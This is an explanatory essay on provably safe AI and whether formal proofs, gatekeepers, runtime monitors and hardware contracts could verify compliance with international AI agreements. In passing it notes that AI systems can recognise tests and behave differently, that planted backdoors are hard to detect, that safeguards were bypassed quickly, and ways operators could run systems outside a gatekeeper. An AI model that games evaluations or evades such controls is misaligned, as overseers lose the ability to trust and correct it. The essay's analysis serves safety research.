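# Provably safe AI and whether it is ready to verify AI behaviour under international agreements

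## What a proof shows and what an inspector needs

Provably safe AI is a family of research programmes that try to guarantee mathematically what an AI system does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim as AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with some known probability. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The idea is older than modern AI. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) pointed out that chip designers already used mathematical proof routinely.

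Governments might want such guarantees so they can tell whether other states are keeping to an agreement that limits how they build or use AI. A proof looks like good evidence between parties who distrust each other, because each can check it without trusting whoever wrote it.

"Verification" has two meanings in this subject. Computer scientists use it for formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case that their model of it covers. Arms control specialists mean compliance verification, in which parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Success at formal verification doesn't guarantee success at compliance verification.

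### A proof about a small program

A drug pump, for example, might run a routine that calculates a dose from two whole numbers, the patient's weight and a prescribed level. The routine must never output a dose above 10 units, so the programmer adds a last step that returns 10 if the calculated dose exceeds 10 and otherwise returns the calculated dose.

A tester could run the program with a thousand plausible weights, never see a dose above 10, and still miss a bug. For example, a forgotten line from an earlier version might return 50 units whenever the weight is exactly zero, which happens when a nurse leaves the field blank. Testing every combination is impractical. If each of the two inputs is a 32-bit number, there are 2^64 pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and running a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) repeats Edsger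 Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Even so, after twelve years spent mainly on formal methods, Donaldson switched to random testing because it worked on very large programs and proof mostly didn't.

A proof covers every possible case rather than a sample of inputs. Without the forgotten line, the routine has only two cases. If the calculated dose exceeds 10, the output is 10. Otherwise, the output is the calculated dose, which is at most 10. The output therefore never exceeds 10 units, whatever the weight. The forgotten line adds a case in which the proof fails, and a verification tool would typically return an input that triggers it.

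Seshia and colleagues list three inputs that such a tool needs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the property to verify (Φ). The tool checks whether S satisfies Φ in E, written as E, S ⊨ Φ, and answers yes or no. It usually gives a counterexample with a no, and some tools give a certificate with a yes.

Any of those inputs can leave the patient unsafe even when the proof is valid. The property "output at most 10", for example, is true of a routine that always returns zero, and of one that returns minus 5. If the programmer thinks in milligrams and the pump measures in millilitres, the proof is still valid but the patient gets the wrong dose. This difference between the property someone proved and the outcome people wanted is the specification gap, and Donaldson stresses that no amount of proof checking will catch it.

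A proof also relies on a model of the system, which may not match what actually runs. The proof may cover the programmer's code, while the pump runs machine code that a compiler produced from it. When Donaldson gave talks about his tool for verifying programs on graphics chips, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler. They had reason to ask, because a testing tool built by his student Christopher Lidbury later found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming such chips.

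The guarantee also depends on the environment, E. The specification limits each output, on the assumption that the pump calls the routine once an hour. If the pump calls it once a minute, every dose is within the limit and the patient can receive 600 units an hour. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, explains that verifiers write down E to make such assumptions explicit, but writing them down doesn't make them true. All formal guarantees depend on assumptions in this way, so the useful question about any of them is which assumptions it needs and who has checked them.

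Proofs interest suspicious parties because those parties can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. Someone can write out the argument about the pump line by line in a formal language, producing a checkable record called a proof certificate. A proof checker, which is a small trusted program, accepts the certificate only if every step is valid. This checking is mechanical, though finding the proof can take great ingenuity. Donaldson thinks this division of labour suits AI-written proofs very well, since a language model's mistakes can waste time but can't get a false proof past a sound checker.

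A rival government could write the proof instead of a language model. An inspecting state, meaning the party that seeks evidence that another party complies, would lose nothing by letting its adversary do this, as long as it had its own checker, the specification and the exact program. But the adversary might not hand over the program.

### Worst-case guarantees and bounds on a probability

The proof about the pump routine is a worst-case guarantee, meaning it holds for every input the model allows, however unlikely or malicious. Such a guarantee is often impossible to get. If the pump's motor occasionally delivers slightly more than the routine commands, no proof can show that the patient never receives more than 10 units. But given a mathematical description of the motor's errors, an engineer might prove that the probability of exceeding 10 units is at most one in a million per dose. This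 proved bound on a probability permits some failures. Hospitals that give ten million doses a year could expect up to ten overdoses even if the proof is correct.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, judges probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems but warns that they can miss rare events. These guarantees also depend on assumptions about which inputs a system will receive, and those assumptions may not hold in practice.

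A proved bound also differs from an estimate based on testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. If the car fails on each mile independently with probability p, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). A car that fails once in a million miles on average therefore has about a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. It takes roughly three million failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the inference no longer holds if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used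 to them.

The choice of guarantee matters more to an inspecting state than to a hospital, because the other side chooses the inputs. A failure rate of at most one in a million over ordinary requests offers little protection if the operator can find a request that causes a failure and send it repeatedly. A worst-case guarantee rules that out, provided its assumptions hold.

### Why a language model is a harder object

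A person can read the pump routine and find the line that contains the limit. A large language model, a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, has no such line. Its code is mostly repetitive arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on its weights, many billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Seshia and colleagues contrast trained networks with the systems that formal verification traditionally handles, which are known programs or circuits, and where the main difficulty is making the system's description smaller. They considered trained networks hard to model even with thousands of parameters.

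Better tools might solve the problem of size, but the missing specification is, if anything, a deeper problem. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a component that tells humans from other objects in a camera image, and suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. A requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and doesn't refer to any learned component. This is a good solution where harm can be measured as a distance or a dose. It's much less clear what to measure for a language model that must not help anyone build a biological weapon, because whether a paragraph of text helps depends on who reads it and what they do next.

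A requirement about consequences can only be stated with a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, not to outcomes. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, aims to supply such a model, though they concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general. *Science of Safe AI* reports that properties concerning meaning typically have no analytical form, and that strong bounds on language models are difficult to achieve in practice. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as a basic constraint on formal verification even for ordinary programs, and adds that existing methods offer little help in judging whether a specification captures what its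 author intended.

One part of a language model does have a clean specification. Donaldson observes that the next token (the word or fragment the model produces) is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. He and his collaborators hope to prove that fast, heavily optimised serving software computes exactly that function. An inspecting state could use such a proof only to establish that the software runs the weights faithfully, since the proof would hold whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

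Testing is the fallback when a proof isn't available, but it can miss problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also cite work showing that a developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input, and that finding it is cryptographically hard for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. That risk may seem remote to a company's customers, but it is harder to dismiss between rival states, where the developer is the party under suspicion.

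### Checking whether a rival complies

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification of an agreement as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, such as satellite images, on-site inspections and exchanges of data. These checks detect and deter violations, and they let a complying state demonstrate its compliance. The paper assumes that a state takes part in the checks while looking for ways around them. The people behind a treaty violation try to hide it, which makes the task very different from looking for bugs in the pump.

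Inspectors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm over innocent activity. Making a check more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones when violations are rare. Suppose a method catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent cases. In 1,000 checks, two of which involve real violations, inspectors will probably catch both but will also falsely accuse the other side about 50 times. Fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real, and an agreement between rivals might not survive so many false accusations.

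A sound proof checker doesn't accept a false proof, so it misses no violations within the formal model. But a failed attempt at a proof is very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Donaldson's graphics-chip tool sometimes reported possible errors in correct programs, and at first glance users couldn't tell those reports from real bugs. If a state fails to produce a certificate for its AI model, the AI may be dangerous, or the proof may be too hard to find.

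The number of missed violations a state will tolerate depends on the stakes. In 1988 George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told legislators that no verification was absolute, and defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as verifiable enough. States held off joining the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had settled how to verify it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol. Harack and colleagues report that this was partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see AI as decisive for military power, their demands for verification look likely to be closer to those for chemical weapons than biological ones, or even stricter.

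Inspection can also expose secrets a state wants to protect. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state complies, but not so much that it endangers the state. Where no level of monitoring does both, the two sides can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer one. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that could use the information to attack his regime. The trade-off doesn't always prevent agreement. In a later book, Vaynman finds that some adversaries accept intensive verification even while expecting deception, particularly when domestic politics make the future uncertain. The problem is acute for AI because the weights and training data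 an inspector would most like to see are also what a state would most like to protect.

### The three claims

An inspecting state that wants to rely on a proof about a rival's AI therefore needs evidence for three separate claims:

1. A stated property holds of a particular model.
2. That model is the one running.
3. Nothing undeclared is running.

In the hospital example, an inspector holds a valid proof that version 7 of the dosing routine never outputs more than 10 units. The proof remains valid even if the bedside pump still runs version 6, or if a pump in a store cupboard is missing from the inventory and runs unknown software.

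Mathematics can in principle settle whether a model has a given property. Anyone with the exact weights, the exact specification, a certificate and a proof checker can repeat the check and get the same answer.

An inspector also needs to know whether that model is the one running on a particular machine at a particular time. A model's weights are numbers in a file, and an operator can swap the file or change the numbers with a little further training. The old proof then no longer applies. Evidence of which model is running might come from attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it ran, or from a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Either could show beyond reasonable doubt that a machine is running a certain model, even if nobody has examined how that model behaves.

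Showing that nothing undeclared is running is harder in a different way. A proof covers every case in its model, but a hidden data centre isn't in the model. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparably simple way to prove that it lacks one. Inspectors work around this by starting from what a state declares, looking for omissions by other means, and keeping count of scarce inputs. If a state owns 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for what 97,000 of them are doing, a hidden project can use at most 3,000. That limit holds only if the total of 100,000 is right, and secret chip production would make it wrong. The evidence that nothing is hidden comes from inventories, inspections and intelligence reports, and a better theorem about the declared model adds nothing to it. A state that is 99 percent sure of the proof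 but only 60 percent sure that it has found every data centre can be at most 60 percent sure that all three claims are true.

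## What the proposals would deliver

The main proposals for provably safe AI focus on the first of the three claims, that a stated property holds for a particular model. Depending on the proposal, the proof may be about a program, a chip, the effects of an action on the world, or the training process that produced a model. Their proponents agree that testing alone won't be enough for very capable systems.

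### Why the authors want more than tests

As the self-driving car example showed, conclusions from testing depend on the assumption that a system will meet similar inputs in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives several reasons to expect this assumption to fail. A very capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. It is also likely to change the world around it and so meet situations that no tester imagined. An attacker may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems can already recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

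Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but physics already described the forces and materials in bridges well, and nobody has an equally good theory of what people do with an AI system's advice.

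*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have only finitely many states, the paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This is right about a mathematical description of a computer, but an adversary attacks the physical machine. The paper itself mentions a chip backdoor that opens when a rare instruction has sufficiently charged a hidden capacitor, which a description of the chip's logic alone wouldn't include.

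These arguments establish that tests can't provide a guarantee, but not that proofs can provide one for the real world. A proof replaces an assumption about future inputs with assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down. That is an advantage between rival states, because each side can challenge an assumption it can read.

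### Programs and chips that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof certificate, which the receiving machine must check before running the program. Early uses involved modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to advanced AI and to physical devices.

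In the proposals, a provably compliant system is anything that provably meets a formal specification, whether it is hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware checks before a device acts, and provably compliant hardware is a device governed by such a contract. People could change the rules only under a "meta-contract", which might set out a voting procedure.

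One proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety. When someone sent the synthesiser a sequence, a secure chip inside it would check the accompanying certificate and let the machine run only if the certificate was valid. If someone opened the case to bypass the chip, sensors would detect the intrusion and erase the cryptographic keys.

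Defining a dangerous DNA sequence is hard, but some contracts need no definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest AI chips that work only in certain places, software that expires on a set date, and chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running. Whoever issues the tokens could shut the chips down by stopping the supply. Rules like these are much easier to write into an agreement than a rule against harmful behaviour.

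If every advanced chip worked this way, the chips would help an inspecting state check all three claims. Chips that accept only certified programs would limit what both declared and hidden data centres could run. But this requires every chip to comply, and a state that manufactures its own chips could leave the check out. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard but don't explain how rivals would come to adopt and police it. They also list sensors that an adversary can't fool and a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve.

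On the software side, they describe four tasks: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. Humans would keep control of the specification, and AI would do the other three tasks. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct the hardest tasks. AI systems have since improved at both, in work now often called vericoding. The program that checks the proofs can be small. One for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code.

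### Replacing a network with ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about a large language model directly, because its inner workings look too messy. They expect the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme will generally not be neural networks. They value networks mainly because they learn well. A developer can improve a network by adjusting its weights a little at a time, whereas searching through all possible programs for a good one is hopeless. But once the network has found a good algorithm, they think an ordinary program could run it just as efficiently.

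Sorting is the simplest case. A developer trains a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions until it sorts new lists correctly. An analysis tool then extracts the learned procedure from the network's weights and writes it as ordinary code. A verifier proves that the code always returns the same items in the right order. The developer then deploys the code and discards the network.

This route has the advantage that the analysis tool doesn't need to be trustworthy, and even a rival state could carry out the extraction. The proof is about the extracted code, so a mistake in the extraction can't make the proof wrong. Code that doesn't match the network either fails verification or meets the specification anyway.

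It is unclear whether anyone can extract the abilities that make large models useful. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to do it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, and with AI systems that would automate that work. They also consider asking a model to write down what it knows as code, but worry that this might require human-level general intelligence, which would be too late for their purpose. They suggest sorting as a benchmark problem but report no extraction experiment of their own. Even if extraction worked perfectly, developers would still have to specify what a program that replaces a chatbot should do.

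Dalrymple and colleagues mention extraction as an alternative to their framework but suspect that it may often be harder. They point out that the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is much more complicated. Likewise, it may be easier to describe the world an AI system acts in than how the system decides what to do.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and Wing, presents its framework as a family that includes those researchers' separate proposals. David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme on the idea.

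Suppose the hospital replaces the pump's simple routine with an AI controller that sets a dose every hour from the patient's readings. Doctors want the drug never to reach a toxic level in the blood, and a limit on each dose can't ensure that. The framework needs a world model of how doses affect the patient, a specification of the toxic level and a verifier. The specification ψ assigns the controller π and the world model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a toxic level. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result is in an acceptable range, which the authors think society should ideally choose by collective deliberation.

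**World model.** Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about patients stay implicit in the training data.
- At level 1 the developer trains a simulator that nobody can read.
- At level 2 machine learning produces models of cause and effect, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to models scientists already accept.
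- At level 3 human experts, here pharmacologists, fully audit those models.
- At level 4 someone formally proves that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- At level 5 no model is necessary, because the specification covers all possible worlds.

The proof that the old pump routine never outputs more than 10 units belongs at level 5, the top of the scale, because it guarantees so little that it holds no matter what happens to the patient.

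People are the hardest thing to model. One proposal is to list a range of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and require the verifier to prove safety for all of them. This would suit an inspecting state, which can't predict a rival operator's choices and would rather assume the worst. But widening the range makes it harder to prove that anything is safe.

The paper also shows how doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a valid proof of safety over n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the real system stays safe. If ε is one in a thousand per hour, the guarantee falls to about 49 percent over a 30-day hospital stay (720 hours). If ε is one in a million, the same proof supports a guarantee above 99.9 percent.

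The scale for specifications starts at level 0, which has no specification. At level 1, a group of people judges whether the system is safe, and at level 2, an AI system interprets a rule in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules by hand for limited properties, such as a maximum drug level. At level 4, the rule is formal but relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. For example, a rule against leaving patients in pain might use a network that detects pain. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the specification and people audit every part. At level 6, people write specifications by hand for comprehensive safety properties. Level 7 would capture everything people might want in every context.

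Rival governments would probably find level 3 easiest to agree on, because each can read the rule and see what it excludes. At level 4 they would also have to agree to rely on a neural network's output. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. A capable controller could find treatments that pass the pain detector but leave the patient in agony. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rule can forbid some safe actions in order to rule out all the dangerous ones.

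Most of the **verifier** scale describes increasingly rigorous testing. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Level 1 uses improvised tests, level 2 standard tests, and level 3 randomised tests built from templates. Levels 4 and 5 search automatically for failures, first from outside the system and then using its internal states. At level 6 the search would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 7 it looks first where failures seem likely. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked after a limited time. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof.

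The authors think strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows estimates that become correct only as computing time grows without limit. An inspecting state should be wary of these estimates, since they can be badly wrong when it has to decide.

### A bound that one line of algebra can check

A small example shows what a level 9 verifier might produce. Suppose the patient's drug level, measured relative to normal, starts at 0. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.25 and falls by 1 with probability 0.75. Harm occurs if it ever reaches 10.

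The developer supplies a certificate, the function V(x) = 3^(x−10), where x is the current level. V triples when the level rises and shrinks to a third when it falls, so its expected value after one step is

0.25 × 3V(x) + 0.75 × V(x)/3 = 0.75V(x) + 0.25V(x) = V(x).

V therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. V equals 1 at the harm level, because 3^0 = 1.

Let p be the probability that the level ever reaches 10, and suppose we stop tracking the level if it does. V is 1 in those cases and positive in all others, so its average is at least p. But the average can't exceed the starting value, V(0) = 3^(−10). The probability of harm is therefore at most 3^(−10), about 0.000017, however long the treatment lasts. An inspector can check this without simulating any patients or knowing how the developer found V.

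The weak point is the assumption that the probability of a rise is 0.25. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of ever reaching 10 is (3/7)^10, about 0.0002, which is twelve times the bound. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would not match the real patient. If someone could increase the probability to 0.5, the level would be certain to reach 10 eventually.

A cautious developer could allow for this by using V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10), which never rises in expectation as long as the probability of a rise in x is 0.3 or less. This certificate proves a weaker bound of 0.0002, but it still holds if the model is less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend that world models overestimate relevant effects where feasible.

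### Using the result while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues would let an AI system affect the world only through outputs that the verifier approves. A component called a gatekeeper enforces this. The AI controller proposes a dose, the verifier uses the world model to put an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the gatekeeper passes the dose to the pump only if that limit is low enough. Nobody needs to understand how the controller chose the dose, so the scheme could work with a black-box network.

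A runtime monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. In the drug example, the model predicts about 250 rises in 1,000 steps, give or take about 14. If the true probability is 0.3, the monitor will count around 300, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. This works for errors that show up gradually, but it can't help much if the first sign of an error is the harm itself.

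When the monitor finds a problem or the gatekeeper rejects an output, simply shutting the system down may be unsafe. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, and so is stopping some drugs suddenly. The proposal therefore includes a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, the backup would meet fewer requirements and rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A hospital might use a simple fixed schedule of low doses.

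They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A short period reduces how much the verifier has to prove and gives errors in the world model less time to build up. This approach suits a pump better than a system whose harmful effects might appear months later, such as one that designs new molecules.

Dalrymple and colleagues think certificates could help parties coordinate even if they don't trust each other, and they compare this to the checks that helped make several nuclear treaties possible. But a gatekeeper's guarantee covers only the outputs that pass through it. A hospital has good reason to leave its gatekeeper on, while a state that wants to cheat could run the same AI system without one. An inspecting state would need evidence that the other state has no way to do this, and a certificate for a dose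 or any other output can't provide it.

### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

The drug example had one world model, which might have been wrong. Yoshua Bengio's proposal starts from many rival theories of the world and doesn't require anyone to know which is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give each theory a starting probability, the prior, and update it as data arrive to get the posterior.

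Suppose three theories of how a patient will respond to a dose have posterior probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and predict a toxic reaction with probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 50 percent. The weighted average is about 5.4 percent, which would be a serious underestimate if the third theory is right. Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory. With α at 0.05, all three theories are plausible and the estimate is 50 percent. With α at 0.2, the third theory is excluded and the estimate falls to 1 percent.

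Their theorem limits how large α can be, given δ, an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. The proof uses the same inequality as the drug certificate. One divided by the posterior of the true theory never rises in expectation, so the posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, and the true theory probably stays on the plausible list.

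Bengio and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action earned a reward, but the agent "died" if a reward exceeded a threshold. The simulation had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so 95 percent confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, they did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

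The theorem gives confidence mainly at settings where the guardrail blocks nearly everything, even in a toy world with 1,024 theories. A realistic set would be much larger, which would usually make the prior of the true theory, and so α, far smaller. If the set doesn't include the true theory, the bound doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, along with the computation needed to calculate posteriors and the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimate.

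### The latest form of Bengio's proposal

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. Its system, Scientist AI, still aims to estimate Bayesian probabilities but comes with a different theorem. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analyse agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting goals and the means to act.

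The design has two main features. First, the training data separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says its product is safe. The data record that the company said this, and the system has to judge separately whether it is true. This should teach the system to explain what people say rather than imitate them. Second, developers never reward the system for what happens after it makes a prediction. This restriction, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that trains a model to bring about preferred outcomes.

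The resulting predictor could act as a gatekeeper for other AI systems. For example, if an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to cause a specified harm. The surrounding software blocks the installation if that estimate exceeds the estimate for doing nothing by too much.

The July 2026 theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would make serious harm too likely even behind this guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that

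probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

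Those numbers are invented, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny, since causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which random variation is unlikely to produce. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C. If training happened to favour dangerous predictors strongly enough, the bound could exceed 1, which would make it meaningless.

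The theorem also covers less than the phrase "safe AI" suggests. It measures danger by the probabilities a perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach from the training data, so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal. The authors exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, malicious queries and groups of interacting predictors. They state requirements for sorting facts from claims but don't provide a finished method. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that the same kind of mathematics could produce an agent with guarantees, but the July paper doesn't cover agents.

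The bound would be hard to use between rival states because it assumes the developer is honest. Bengio and colleagues set aside the possibility that someone designs the training data or the prior to steer the system towards harm. They also say their definition of consequence invariance isn't a practical test of a finished model. An inspecting state would need evidence about the whole training run, which a set of weights wouldn't provide.

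### What each guarantee would allow someone to claim

The table lists the claim that each kind of guarantee would support if its developers succeeded, and includes testing for comparison. Every claim also depends on the system that was checked being the one that is running.

| Type of guarantee | What it would allow someone to say | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "We saw no failures in a million trials, so failures are probably rare." | Future inputs resemble the tests, and the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. |
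| Proof about outputs | "This program never outputs a dose above 10 units." | The proof covers the code as the machine executes it, and limiting the output prevents the harm. |
| Proof about outcomes | "The patient's drug level never becomes toxic." | The world model includes every relevant effect, and the specification defines "toxic" correctly. |
| Proved bound on a probability | "The chance of ever reaching the harm level is at most 0.000017." | The probabilities in the world model are correct or err on the side of caution. |
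| Guarantee in the limit | "Our estimate of the risk will become correct with enough computing time." | The calculation runs long enough, though nobody may know how long that is. |
| Bayesian harm bound (2024) | "With 95 percent confidence, the risk of this action is no higher than our most cautious plausible theory predicts." | The true theory is in the set, α is small enough for its prior, and the posteriors are accurate. |
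| Scientist AI bound (2026) | "Training is very unlikely to have produced a predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated false answers." | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, training doesn't strongly favour them, the data reveal the relevant hazards, and the developer is honest. |
| Proof about extracted code | "The program that replaced the network always sorts correctly." | The specification captures what people want, and the operator runs the program instead of the network. |
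| Provable contract in hardware | "This chip runs only programs that carry a valid certificate." | The model of the hardware covers every physical attack, the sensors report accurately, and the manufacturer built the chip as designed. |

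## What theory says can be proved

Proposals for provably safe AI could not work if mathematics ruled out the proofs they need. Critics have based objections of this kind on the theory of computation, and have raised others about how mathematics relates to the world. These objections differ greatly in how much they rule out.

### No procedure can decide every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that people often cite against formal verification. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs a dose above 10", rather than properties of how it is written, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". Rice proved that if some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

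The drug pump example shows why. Suppose someone had a procedure that could determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs a dose above 10. Take any program P and write a dosing routine that first runs P and then, if P finishes, outputs 50. This routine outputs a dose above 10 exactly when P finishes. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

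The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. The original pump routine has one because of its last step. The property would remain provable even if a programmer replaced the calculation before that step with something nobody understands, as long as the calculation could reach the pump only through the last step. A gatekeeper relies on the same idea. It can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, so it doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe.

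A proof system that never certifies an unsafe program must leave some safe programs without a certificate. Engineers can usually accept this because they can rewrite a program until the proof works. Rival states would have to agree in advance not to run any program without a certificate, even if it is safe.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and then stops, so a procedure could in principle try every input. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a true safety property of a finite machine always has a proof, but the proof is not guaranteed to be short, and one that lists every input could be far too long to write down.

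*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) raises the related worry that someone has to check the proof checker. The paper explains that a checker can't simply be trusted to verify itself, because a bug might make it wrongly report that it is correct, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself. The sensible response is to stop at a checker short enough for people to read, like the 300-line one for Metamath. Two rival states could each write their own and compare the results. The worry is a good reason to keep checkers small, but it is a weak objection to proofs.

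### Checking a neural network can take exponentially long

A large network has too many possible inputs to try them all, so it matters whether some faster method always works. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave strong evidence that none does. The paper covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The verification question is whether any input within stated ranges leads to a forbidden output.

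Katz and colleagues showed that this question is NP-complete. If a violation exists, anyone can confirm it quickly by running the network on the offending input. But nobody knows a method that finds violations quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which researchers have sought fast methods for decades without success.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has switches that are on (1) or off (0), and a list of conditions such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are 1 when the corresponding option holds and 0 when it doesn't, a ReLU can compute whether the condition holds:

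1 − max(0, 1 − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)).

This equals 1 if at least one option holds and 0 otherwise. With n conditions, the results add up to n only if every condition holds, so the network can output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

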